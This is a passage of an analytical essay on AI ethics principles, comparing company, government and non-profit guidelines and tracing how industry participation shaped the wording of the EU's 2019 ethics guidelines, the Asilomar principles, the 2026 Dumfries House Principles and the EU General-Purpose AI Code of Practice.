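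Companies covered fewer topics than the other two groups, consulted fewer people and said less about law. Their documents were also about a third as long, and Schiff and colleagues accept that length could explain some of the differences. Companies' average score was lower too, but it includes a zero for every topic that a document omits. When the team left those zeros out, all three groups averaged between 1.5 and 1.63, so companies seem to have picked fewer topics rather than treated each one more superficially.

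The figures on consultation depend on what each organization disclosed about how it drafted its document, so a company that held workshops but never mentioned them would be counted as not having consulted anyone. Schiff and colleagues treat discussion of law as a rough sign that an author has thought about putting principles into practice, but they acknowledge other explanations. Governments often publish such documents to prepare for legislation, while companies tend to write for customers and concentrate on complying with existing law.

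The groups also chose different topics. Company documents emphasised problems that engineers can claim to fix, such as biased algorithms and opaque systems. Non-governmental groups gave more space to accountability, misuse and misinformation. Governments gave more space to unemployment and economic growth. One explanation is that each group wrote about what it saw as its own job, which for a software company includes correcting a biased product but not running national employment policy.

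Schiff and colleagues also suggest that some companies may have been trying mainly to look responsible. That would fit the pattern in the company documents, which ranked social responsibility and trust relatively high but were otherwise narrower and engaged less with law. The team found mixed motives among governments too. Economic goals also substantially drove the government documents, though governments were usually more open about this than companies were.

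In Hagendorff's comparison, six industry guidelines covered 6.8 subjects on average, against 10.5 for those by scientists. Hagendorff also classed two very long documents from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, as industry texts, and including them raises the industry average to 9.1. The lower average is consistent with the finding that company texts are narrower, but six texts are too few to prove much.

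The difference that matters most for the strength of a principle may be how organisations propose to achieve transparency. Jobin and colleagues noted in passing that data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main groups to propose audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. An audit can let someone other than the developer judge the system. A technical tool, such as software that explains a system's decisions, may help users a great deal, but the developer still decides whether the explanation is good enough.

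### Similar words, different aims

A computer can compare texts without a list of topics. *Evaluation of Document Similarity* (Suzuki, 2023) used a language model to compare the AI guidelines of 49 technology companies with the ten principles in UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation. The model converts each passage into a list of numbers, and passages with related meanings get similar lists. Comparing the lists produces a score, normally between 0 and 1. NEC, a Japanese technology company, funded the research.

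The average score was 0.64. Privacy came closest to UNESCO's text, at 0.70. Sustainability was furthest from it, at 0.56, and was the lowest-scoring principle for 35 of the 49 companies. Suzuki suggests that existing data protection laws had already pushed companies to take privacy seriously, and that business interests may explain why they neglected sustainability.

The study lacks the comparison needed to support the second suggestion. Sustainability was also rare in Jobin and colleagues' survey of documents from all kinds of authors, appearing in only 14 of 84. Government guidelines might score just as badly against UNESCO's unusually broad definition, which covers culture and working life as well as the environment. Many companies also publish separate sustainability reports, which the study did not include.

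The model measures whether two passages are about related things, so a score of 0.64 does not mean that companies accept 64% of what UNESCO asks. "The company must delete personal data on request" and "the company may delete personal data on request" would probably get very similar scores, although only the first is a promise. The scores for the ten principles rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.87. Suzuki takes this as a sign that the principles depend on one another, but it could also mean that the score mostly reflects a document's length or general style. Suzuki proposes the method as a quick way for regulators to measure how ready companies are for new rules. It could help them find missing subjects, but it is a poor test of compliance.

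*Talking Past Each Other?* (Evers, 2024) instead closely reads policy papers, published principles and consultation responses from the European Commission, Google and Microsoft, dating from 2017 to June 2023. It examines whether the three organizations use the same words separately from whether they mean the same things by them, two questions that surveys tend to merge.

All three sets had principles on safety, privacy, accountability and fairness under nearly identical names. Google had no separate principle on transparency but covered it under accountability, so a survey of headings alone would have missed it.

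The meanings matched less well. On fairness, Google, Microsoft and the EU's 2019 guidelines all concentrated on bias in data and algorithms, but only the EU guidelines also mentioned unfair competition, including price-fixing. This contrast may be weaker than it looks, because Evers treats the guidelines as the Commission's own view, although an expert group wrote them. The Commission and the companies disagreed more clearly about the purpose of voluntary principles, which the Commission saw as a step towards law and the companies considered sufficient.

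That disagreement had few consequences until the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The proposal required the data behind high-risk systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Google replied that such perfection was "not technically feasible", and Microsoft called the requirement "unworkable in some scenarios and inadequate in others". Both companies also opposed giving authorities full access to their datasets and source code, citing security, trade secrets and data protection. They preferred rules that set a result and let the company choose how to achieve it.

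Evers concludes that the prospect of binding law pushed the companies to reveal their real preferences. They may instead have had nothing specific to object to before, since a principle such as "AI should be fair" does not specify what a dataset must contain. Their objection to the dataset rule was also reasonable, because no large collection of real-world data is free of errors. The final Act requires error-free data only "to the best extent possible". This change matches what the companies wanted, but that does not show that their objections caused it. Evers is similarly careful about causes, and the study's evidence comes from two companies and from passages that one researcher selected.

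### What counting cannot show

Recording only whether a principle is present hides how strongly its author stated it. Hagendorff marks safety as present in both the EU guidelines, which are 16,546 words long, and Microsoft's principles, which cover six subjects in 75 words. Schiff and colleagues give even a one-sentence principle the top score if it appears in a short document and clearly expresses the topic. This is fair to short documents, but "AI systems should be safe" can then score as highly as ten pages of testing requirements.

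Comparing published principles can be misleading. *Ethics Without Teeth?* reports that every Asian declaration it studied mentioned safety, and it describes the emphasis on safety in Europe's national declarations as weaker. Yet the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for prohibited uses of AI. A European government may have less reason to list safety in a declaration when the law already covers it.

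Some researchers have tried to record more than the subjects that documents cover. Jobin and colleagues noted the intended audience of each document. Of the 84 documents, 24 were written for the author's own staff, members or similar groups, 27 were for several groups, and 13 did not specify an audience. Schiff and colleagues considered recording whether a document proposed any monitoring and whether outsiders would do it, but dropped the idea because most documents proposed none or were too unclear to code reliably. *Ethics Without Teeth?* places most of its declarations in the lowest of its three tiers of enforceability, which is for texts with no accompanying law, oversight body or duty to report. These tiers describe the institutions around a text and do not cover its wording.

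The table below compares the main safety clauses of five texts on five parts of a commitment. Four are principle sets or recommendations from public bodies or expert groups. The fifth is Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard*, a set of internal rules whose second version the company published in 2022.

| Text | Actor | Verb | Qualifier | Judge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation, as revised in 2024 | None named | Systems "should be" robust, secure and safe | No "unreasonable" risks; override mechanisms "as appropriate" | None named | People can override, repair or retire a harmful system "as needed" |
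| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | None named | Harms "should be" avoided, prevented and eliminated | "Unwanted" harms | None named | None |
| EU guidelines, final version, 2019 | None named | "Must" for avoiding harm to living beings; "should" for safeguards | Prevent "unacceptable" harm, minimise the rest; measures depend on the risk | The organisation itself, using a voluntary checklist | A fallback plan, such as asking a human operator before continuing |
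| Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | None named | Efforts "should be made" | Continuous improvement, with no level to reach | None named | None |
| Microsoft's standard, 2022 | Microsoft | Plain present tense: Microsoft "evaluates" | The conditions in which it expects a system to work safely | Microsoft | Microsoft fixes problems and informs customers |

UNESCO's clause sets the most ambitious goal, which is to eliminate every unwanted harm. No developer could do this for a technology in wide use, and the clause gives no criteria for deciding which failures are excusable. The OECD sets a weaker standard that a developer could meet, ruling out only unreasonable risks. Its clause covers foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, which makes it harder for a developer to blame the customer for a predictable accident.

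The Beijing clause requires effort rather than a result, so a developer whose systems remain dangerous can comply by continuing to improve them. The EU guidelines contain the only "must" among the five clauses, but like the Asilomar principle on self-improving systems, the sentence is passive and assigns the duty to no one.

Reading a single clause in isolation can also make a text look weaker than it is. The OECD's 2019 safety principle assigned record-keeping and risk management to "AI actors", meaning the people and organisations that build or operate AI systems. The 2024 revision moved these duties to the accountability principle, so the safety clause no longer names who is responsible, but the Recommendation still contains the duties. Similarly, a neighbouring Beijing principle calls for researchers and developers to take concrete action against the risks of their products.

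Microsoft's clause is the only one that identifies who must act, and its present tense is as firm as "must" in a document of this kind. It covers less than UNESCO's, which also includes the environment and ecosystems. It also lets Microsoft define safe performance and the acceptable rate of error for each system, so the company could follow the standard and still release a product that outsiders consider dangerous.

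Microsoft's firmer wording comes from an internal rulebook, where a company can give orders to its own staff. Its short public list includes a principle that AI systems should perform reliably and safely, which is as loosely worded as any in the table. The OECD and UNESCO have no such authority over developers, and they need the agreement of dozens of governments. Suzuki found that most of the 49 companies gave no clear action plans or criteria for applying their principles, and named Microsoft as one of the few that had set requirements. The comparison therefore does not show that companies in general write firmer principles than public bodies.

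None of the five clauses appoints an outside judge, a weakness the company and the public bodies share. The EU guidelines come closest, because their section on accountability asks that independent auditors be able to examine safety-critical systems, but they do not require such audits.

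## Principles drafted with companies at the table

Published principles rarely show which wording their drafters rejected. But participants or organisers have described some of what happened before the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, the Asilomar principles and the Dumfries House Principles were published. Employees of AI companies helped draft all three. The EU process left the fullest record, with a public draft and complaints from members of the drafting group.

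### The EU's expert group

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policies and investments. *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members, counted 23 people from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Trade association representatives brought the industry total to 26, half of the group. Ten members came from organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights, and four were experts in ethics.

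Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was one of the four. In slides from March 2019 that the European Parliament published, he divided the same 52 people into 23 from companies, 19 from universities and ten from civil society. The slides have no category for trade associations, so industry looks smaller than in Klöver and Fanta's count.

Some companies also had more than one link to the group. The German software company SAP had its own AI expert there and belonged to Digitaleurope, a trade association with a seat. The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that the composition was "too industry-dominated" and found it remarkable that the group had no academic expert on data protection. The Commission had chosen the members, so the imbalance was a government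 decision.

The group gave Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, the job of proposing *red lines*: things that nobody in Europe should do with AI, whatever the benefits. After several workshops they had a list. Klöver and Fanta mention four items on it:

- research on autonomous weapons
- citizen scoring, in which an authority rates people's general conduct
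- automated identification of people by face recognition
- AI systems that hide the fact that they are machines

In an April 2019 article for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, Metzinger wrote that Ala-Pietilä gently asked whether the pair could take out the phrase "non-negotiable". Many industry representatives, together with other members who wanted a "positive vision" of AI, then insisted on removing the term "red lines". By his account, the group deleted three of the proposed lines and weakened the rest.

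Pachl gave a similar account, saying that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, had worked to have "red lines" removed from the text and to make AI look good in it. Digitaleurope's members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined Klöver and Fanta's request for comment.

Two members with different jobs gave similar accounts of who wanted the change. Their accounts are better evidence of influence than the guidelines alone. But both had lost the argument, and the people they accused did not give their reasons. Metzinger also said that members from outside industry wanted the change.

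There were respectable reasons to resist the label "non-negotiable". The group had no power to prohibit anything, so by using the label in a voluntary guideline it would have claimed an authority it lacked. A ban on automated face recognition, read literally, would also cover a phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it, so someone could object to that wording and still oppose mass surveillance. Klöver and Fanta do not report whether any member made these arguments.

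### The draft and the final text

The group published a draft in December 2018 and the final guidelines in April 2019. The draft already discussed the disputed uses under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", with a note that members had not agreed on how far these uses were a concern. The change of label that Metzinger complained about had therefore largely happened before the public saw any text, so comparing only the two published versions would not reveal it.

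Between December and April, some of the wording became stronger and some became weaker. The table compares how the two versions treat four disputed uses and long-term risks.

| Subject | December 2018 draft | April 2019 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Raise fundamental ethical concerns, but could reduce unintended casualties | Raise the same concerns; the possible benefit is gone |
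| Citizen scoring | Large-scale moral scoring by public authorities endangers freedom | The warning also covers private actors, and any scoring needs a clear justification |
| Automated identification | Where law or core values do not clearly warrant it, assume that people have not consented | Existing law must clearly warrant it; any consent must be meaningful and verifiable |
| Concealed AI | A person "always has to know" whether they are dealing with a machine | People "should always know" |
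| Long-term risks | The main text gives artificial consciousness and self-improving general AI as examples | The examples move to a footnote, which adds that many members find them unrealistic |

The passage on concealed AI became weaker when "has to" changed to "should", though both versions made the people who build and use AI responsible for telling users.

The guidance on citizen scoring changed in the opposite direction. The December draft said that people should ideally be able to opt out. The April text kept this and added that where opting out was not possible, people must have a way to challenge and correct their scores, which gave them something definite to ask for. It also added private actors, extending to companies a warning that had covered only governments.

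The passage on identification is harder to classify as strengthened or weakened. The draft's assumption that people had not consented put the burden on whoever wanted to identify them. The final version dropped that assumption but used "must" to require a clear basis in existing law. The change removed an ethical obstacle for companies that had a legal basis for face recognition, but made the wording firmer for those that didn't.

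The public consultation may explain some of the improvements. It drew more than 500 responses and closed on 1 February 2019. According to the timetable in Metzinger's slides, the group met on 14 February to seek "consensus in principle" on two of the three chapters and was due to deliver the finished guidelines on 20 March. Members had less than seven weeks to work through the responses and settle their disputes. Such a tight deadline gives people a reason to accept wording that nobody likes much, even if none of them wants a weaker text.

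A less noticeable change was the removal of a plan for organisations to endorse the guidelines. The December draft would have let them do so formally and voluntarily, but the April version instead invited them to try out a checklist and send feedback. Endorsement would have turned a general recommendation into a company's own commitment, which others could later hold it to. A trial commits a company to very little, although it may have been the better way to find out whether the checklist worked.

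### Tensions, and what remained non-negotiable

Klöver and Fanta point out that the final text uses the words "concerns" and "tensions" where Metzinger wanted prohibitions. "Tensions" refers to conflicts between the group's principles. For example, a system that predicts crime may help prevent harm while restricting people's liberty. Under the guidelines, developers should weigh such conflicts carefully and document their decisions.

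That is sensible advice for many engineering choices, but it treats a possible prohibition as another interest to weigh. A red line against citizen scoring would rule out any system shown to score citizens. Under a duty to weigh and document, the developer can go ahead after writing down why the benefits outweigh the harms.

Metzinger slightly overstated the case when he said that no non-negotiable ethical principles were left in the document. The final guidelines say that some fundamental rights are absolute and may not be balanced against other interests, and give human dignity as the example. They also say that a system should not go ahead in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, a situation that Metzinger's own slides acknowledge can arise.

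In practice, an absolute right to dignity is weaker than a red line because it rules out a use only after somebody decides that the use violates dignity, and the guidelines leave that decision to the organisation building the system. A red line such as "Do not score citizens" is much easier to apply, since an outsider can often tell whether a government is scoring people, while reasonable people can disagree about what dignity requires.

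The group divided differently over long-term risks. Metzinger and others had written a passage about systems that might become conscious or escape human control. Metzinger thought these outcomes very unlikely but still worth attention. Klöver and Fanta report that the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the passage stayed. Both were academics, although Floridi had recently agreed to advise Google on ethics.

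Klöver and Fanta write that the section disappeared except for a footnote. The final guidelines did keep a short paragraph recommending regular assessment of long-term concerns, but what those concerns might be was explained only in the footnote. The people who forced this change seem to have found the subject speculative, though a commercial objection would have changed the finished text in the same way.

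### Metzinger's verdict

Metzinger still called the guidelines "the best and most substantial document we have on the planet so far". The slides listed as bad news that industry had dominated the guidelines and that their concrete recommendations had "no real normative substance". They listed as good news that neither China nor the United States had anything nearly as good, and that the text was an excellent first step.

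These judgments are consistent, because a document can be better than every rival and still fall well short of what its drafters could have written. Klöver and Fanta also found the guidelines unusually concrete. Under them, developers should assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before building it, and people should be able to demand an explanation of decisions that strongly affect their lives. The drafters did not soften every requirement that was hard to meet. They kept the demand for explanations even though, as the member Sabine Köszegi of TU Wien noted, explaining AI decisions needed further research.

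Metzinger's larger complaint was ethics washing, which the slides define as organising ethical debates "in order to" delay, avoid or replace regulation. This definition requires intent. The group did break off its discussion of laws in November 2018, but according to Klöver and Fanta, it did so because members feared missing the deadline for the guidelines. They add that the pause suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, but this is weak evidence that Digitaleurope planned it.

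In June 2019 the group published its policy recommendations, which called for a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals. Two months earlier, the same members, including the same companies, had declined to call such scoring a red line. Perhaps a ban was easier to accept in advice to legislators, because a law would define the prohibited practice and apply equally to competitors.

### Which red lines became law

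The AI Act's prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025, cover part of Metzinger and Bergmann's list. The Act bans citizen scoring by public and private bodies if it leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. Deciding whether treatment is unjustified or disproportionate still requires some weighing, but a regulator or court now does it.

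Only some uses of face recognition are prohibited. Police may not use AI to identify people remotely and in real time in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people, stopping an imminent terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. Companies may not build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. Many other uses, including unlocking a phone, remain legal.

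Legislators addressed AI systems that conceal that they are AI by requiring that people be informed, except where it is obvious. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes.

This overlap shows that the 2019 objections to the wording did not settle the matter for good. It also suggests that at least some of the lines were specific enough to write into law, since lawmakers later wrote versions of them. It does not prove that the list led to the prohibitions, because the EU's data protection authorities and many campaign groups had also demanded bans by the time lawmakers settled the text.

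### Asilomar and the 90% rule

Unlike the EU group, the organisers of the 2017 Asilomar conference published their voting rule, so the conference shows more clearly how the need for agreement affects wording.

The Future of Life Institute began by collecting reports on AI from universities, governments, companies and non-profits. It compiled scores of their opinions about what society should do and merged the ones that overlapped. Participants then revised the list and voted on it. Each principle needed support from at least 90% of them.

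Suppose that 100 people vote on three versions of a rule about verification, and that each person can accept as many versions as they like. These figures are invented:

| Version | People who accept it | Passes with a simple majority? | Passes at 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent laboratory must verify every system | 68 | Yes | No |
| Developers should verify every system | 84 | Yes | No |
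| Developers should verify systems where feasible | 95 | Yes | Yes |

All three versions can pass with a simple majority, so the group can choose the strictest, but only the loosest can pass at 90%. At that threshold, eleven people can block any version, even if their reasons differ. One may work for a company and worry about the cost, another may believe that no laboratory could do the work, and a third may distrust laboratories that earn fees from the companies they check.

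A high threshold could also eliminate wording that is too weak, if enough people refused to support it. This happens less often because people who want strict verification will usually accept a mild sentence over none at all, while people who think strict verification is impossible have no reason to accept a sentence that requires it. Metzinger, for example, thought the EU guidelines were much too weak but still preferred having them.

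The three Asilomar principles that contain "must" show what kind of firm wording can pass such a vote. Under one, the use of AI on personal data must not "unreasonably" curtail people's liberty. Under another, people must plan for serious risks with efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". Both qualifiers leave room for disagreement about what the duty involves. The third principle, on self-improving systems, has no such qualifier, but it covers machines that no company at the meeting was selling in 2017, so companies gave up very little by accepting it at the time.

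Another principle openly records that participants could not agree on how capable AI might become. It begins "There being no consensus" and advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. This wording was honest and gave readers more information than a vague statement about capabilities would have.

Critics have objected to both the process and the results. In February 2017 the science policy researchers Jack Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard called in the *Guardian* for "messy, democratic discussions" about the future of AI. The conference was by invitation, so the 90% figure measured agreement among people the Future of Life Institute had chosen. Thousands of others signed the principles later, but they could only accept or reject a finished list.

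A private meeting does not have to be democratic to publish its opinions, and the Asilomar list bound nobody. The objection that the process was undemocratic became more serious in 2018, when the California legislature endorsed the list in a resolution, giving it public authority. Requiring a high level of agreement protects attendees in the minority from wording they cannot accept, but it does nothing for people who were never invited, such as workers whose jobs an AI system might replace.

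### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest of the three texts came from a quicker and more private process. On 17 September 2026, King Charles III met AI leaders, including Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. Constantin (2026) reports in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that the King urged them to keep the technology under human control.

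The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then ran confidential talks on the text. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed, along with others from government, universities, civil society and philanthropy. Ditchley published the principles on 4 December, eleven weeks after the September meeting.

Confidential talks can help rivals reach agreement, because a company can concede a point without press coverage. They also leave outsiders without an earlier draft to compare with the final text. The King said at the launch that the drafting had involved robust debate and some disagreement, but the public does not know who disagreed or what changed as a result.

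Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the headings of all ten principles. The table sorts them by verb.

| Verb | What the headings say |
|---|---|
| Plain statements | AI is an essential engine of human progress; it is common sense to be prudent at the frontier; the principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital |
| "Must" | AI must serve human beings and the environment; human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate |
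| "Should" | Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable; AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design; its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly |
| "Can and should" | AI can and should expand opportunities for fulfilling work; it can and should widen the benefits of education |

None of the ten headings has a company as its grammatical subject, and none would count as a commitment under the rules Zhu used to identify commitments in company safety frameworks. "AI must serve human beings" is firmly worded, but a program cannot take responsibility for breaking it, and the heading leaves unclear whether the duty falls on the developer, the customer or the government.

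The heading on prudence is even less demanding. It presents caution in developing the most capable systems as good, but does not require it of anyone or specify what it would involve. George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, was more specific at the launch, saying in Ditchley's announcement that people building AI had a responsibility to ensure "that safety sets the pace of progress". He named who has the duty and implied that safety should come before speed, but his remark is not part of the principles.

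The heading on accountability says that human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, says instead that humans must always be in control because the "stakes are ultimate". "Because" gives a reason for a rule about all AI, whereas "where" limits the rule to some decisions. Accountability also differs from control, since a manager can be accountable for a machine's decision without having been able to stop it.

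### The practical implications

The headings are the weakest part of the document. Each is followed by a set of "practical implications", some of which are much more specific. According to Thesis9, which cites Politico, one of them calls for a right of appeal to a human whenever AI plays a part in the most important decisions about health, justice, education and security. An outsider could check whether a hospital or court offers such an appeal. The text would still need to specify who must provide it and which decisions qualify.

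Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports a rule that only a human may decide to kill or convict someone, or to refuse them care or freedom. This is stricter than a right of appeal, which lets a machine decide first and a person correct it later. As Faisal describes it, the rule makes no exception for a machine that is cheaper or more accurate than a person, which brings it close to a red line.

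However, it would be easy to satisfy on paper, because a judge who accepts a machine's recommendation after ten seconds has still formally made the decision. A stronger version would require the judge to have enough time and information to reach a different conclusion.

According to Faisal, the document says that AI should create good jobs and protect the entry-level roles where young people begin their careers. Companies that sell automation have reason to dislike this sentence, so its inclusion suggests that they did not remove everything inconvenient. But the sentence does not make anyone responsible for protecting those roles. An AI company could say that employers are responsible, and employers could say that they have to keep up with competitors.

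The text also addresses local opposition to data centres, warning that infrastructure may not be environmentally or politically sustainable if companies build it without involving the community or if it damages the environment. This is a prediction, so a company that ignores it may face the consequences but will not have broken a promise.

The Dumfries House text takes a stronger position on existential risk than the EU guidelines did. According to ABC News, it says developers must address unintended consequences of AI, including "potential existential risks". In 2019, two academics threatened to leave the EU group over a passage on similar dangers. By 2026, the companies' leaders were discussing these dangers in public, and Hassabis called for far more money and talent for safety research at the launch. The wording a group can agree on therefore depends on what its members believe at the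 time as well as on who they work for.

### Whether the companies signed

Press accounts differ on what the companies did. Thesis9 refers to "signatories" and says powerful AI companies have put their names to the statement. Faisal's headline says the companies "agreed" the rules, but the article reports that the document lists no signatories. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) uses the more cautious "developed with", and KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* (2026) says no signatories are confirmed.

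The organisers' statements support the cautious accounts. Ditchley's announcement lists companies whose people contributed to the principles, but lists none as signatories. In *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, written for the King's charity, D'Cruz (2026) thanks those who attended the summit and "contributed to their development". Osborne said "We welcome" the principles, which expresses approval without promising to follow them.

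On this evidence, people from the six companies helped to develop the principles and at least OpenAI publicly welcomed them, but no company is known to have signed them. According to Ditchley's account of the September meeting, the King had asked participants to consider whether a set of principles could be "collectively championed", which may be what the organisers had hoped for. Championing principles is a weaker commitment than adopting them, and the announcement does not say that the companies agreed even to champion them.

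If a company had signed the principles and then sold a system that denied people care with no human involved, critics could accuse it of breaking its word. As things stand, they can say only that it acted against principles its staff had helped to develop, though that could still be embarrassing. Thesis9 argues that campaigners, journalists and regulators now have something concrete to quote, even without a signature.

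Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles but thought they were not enough. In remarks to the BBC, reported by Thesis9, he pointed to recent cyber-attacks and to warnings that AI could soon undermine the encryption that protects online data. He said these showed that companies could not go on acting as though they alone decided what happens. He also criticised governments for courting AI companies with incentives while those companies warned about their own products.

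That criticism concerns who makes the decisions, so better wording would answer only part of it. Even with "must" in every line, the text would leave companies in charge if they remained the only judges of their own conduct. John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, was more positive in Ditchley's announcement but identified a related gap. The ten headings do not specify who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, and Lazar said that putting the principles into practice means being clear about this.

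Companies may also have gained publicity from taking part, whatever the text required. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that there was "a certain sort of cachet" in coming to Buckingham Palace, where the launch took place. A stricter document launched there would have brought the same publicity, so the royal reception is weak evidence of who wanted which wording.

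### Why agreement loosens wording

In all three cases, the drafters needed people with different interests to accept the same text, so wording that any of them could not accept was unlikely to survive. Wording can be lost this way even when everyone acts in good faith. An engineer may object to requiring a test that does not exist, a lawyer to a duty the company might breach by accident, and an academic to including a risk that seems like science fiction. If each objection removes a few words, the final text may be weaker than most of the group would have chosen.

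The same process can hide bad faith. A company that wants a weak text can get one by withholding its agreement until the others run out of time, without having to win the argument or admit its motive. Readers of the published version can't distinguish its objection from an engineer's sincere doubt. Metzinger and Pachl's testimony is therefore valuable, even though it comes from one side of a dispute.

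Drafters agree to firm wording more easily when they don't expect it to burden them. The rule that a human must make the decision to convict applies mainly to courts. The EU group's call for a ban on mass scoring was addressed to legislators, and the strictest Asilomar principle concerned machines that did not yet exist. An outside test before each product release is harder to agree on because the companies helping to draft the principles would have to pay for it and might have to delay a launch.

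Instead of dropping a strict sentence, drafters can publish it with the number of members who supported it, or let the minority attach its own version and reasons. The EU group did something similar for long-term risks when it noted in a footnote that some members took the dangers seriously and many did not. It could have added a similar note on the red lines, listing Metzinger and Bergmann's proposals, how many of the 52 members supported each one, and the objectors' reasons.

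## Companies' written amendments to the EU Code of Practice

The drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is much better documented than the confidential talks behind the Dumfries House Principles. The drafters published three drafts and a final text between November 2024 and July 2025. Germany's public lobby register contains papers in which Google, Microsoft and other companies asked for specific changes, so readers can compare a request with the drafts before and after it.

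### What the Code does and who wrote it

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide such models to document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which are large-scale dangers specific to those models' capabilities. The Code sets out steps for meeting these duties.

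Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that they comply with the Act. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in some other way, and the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information. Companies therefore have good reason to argue over the Code's wording.

The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 unpaid experts to write the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Most were academics, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The chairs wrote in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, that the AI Office had selected them partly for their independence, including a lack of financial interests. They had received 427 submissions before they started and 354 on the first draft.

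Companies therefore did not write the text themselves, although some had done so in the EU's 2019 expert group. The chairs did not need the 90% support that the Asilomar organisers required, so they could adopt wording that most participants disliked. But a Code that no major developer signed would have achieved little, so companies could still pressure the chairs by threatening not to sign.

### Who could talk to the drafters

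Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024, but some had much better access to the chairs than others. *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, draws on lobby papers and interviews with insiders. It says the AI Office invited model providers to dedicated workshops with the chairs. Fifteen of those invited, nearly half, were American companies.

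About 350 other organisations, including rights groups, academics and small firms, attended working-group meetings and crowded online plenaries. They had to submit questions in advance and vote on them, and they could not unmute themselves. Sources told the campaigners that participants never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said the groups were told at that point that "there would only be minor changes possible".

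Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Both complaints can be accurate, because other participants outnumbered the developers in the plenaries but were not included in the workshops.

There was also a case for treating providers differently. The AI Act gives them a role in drawing up a code and says civil society and academics may "support the process". Providers are the only companies that have to comply, and they know the most about how their models work. Keeping the minutes from everyone else is harder to defend, because other participants could not answer technical claims they had not heard.

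The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a Microsoft partner award, and Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of the think tank CEPS. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. This work could have influenced the drafting, because a summary can leave out an argument, but the report gives no example of a slanted summary.

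Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its client's privacy, and the Commission had not replied when the report came out. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported in June that Corporate Europe Observatory was taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who examines how EU institutions behave.

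Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of drafting. Members of the European Parliament later objected that most providers had reportedly seen the final draft before others did, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

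The chairs of the working groups on safety did not answer these charges one by one. In a statement accompanying the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts had shaped several rounds of drafting. They acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. The consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the chairs' openness in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025).

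### What the companies asked for

Google's German subsidiary filed the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint paper from several model providers. It is marked "Confidential" on every page and does not name the companies that endorsed it. Microsoft's subsidiary filed a two-page paper on the same draft, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, and a longer one on the next draft, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*.

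The companies lobbied governments as well as the drafters. Google Germany's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), the register entry for Google's work on the Code, lists six submissions to German ministries and members of parliament. Microsoft sent its longer paper to the economy ministry on 8 April 2025, according to Microsoft Deutschland's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). This was nine days after the chairs' deadline for written comments, but Germany, like every EU member, had a seat on the board that would assess the finished Code.

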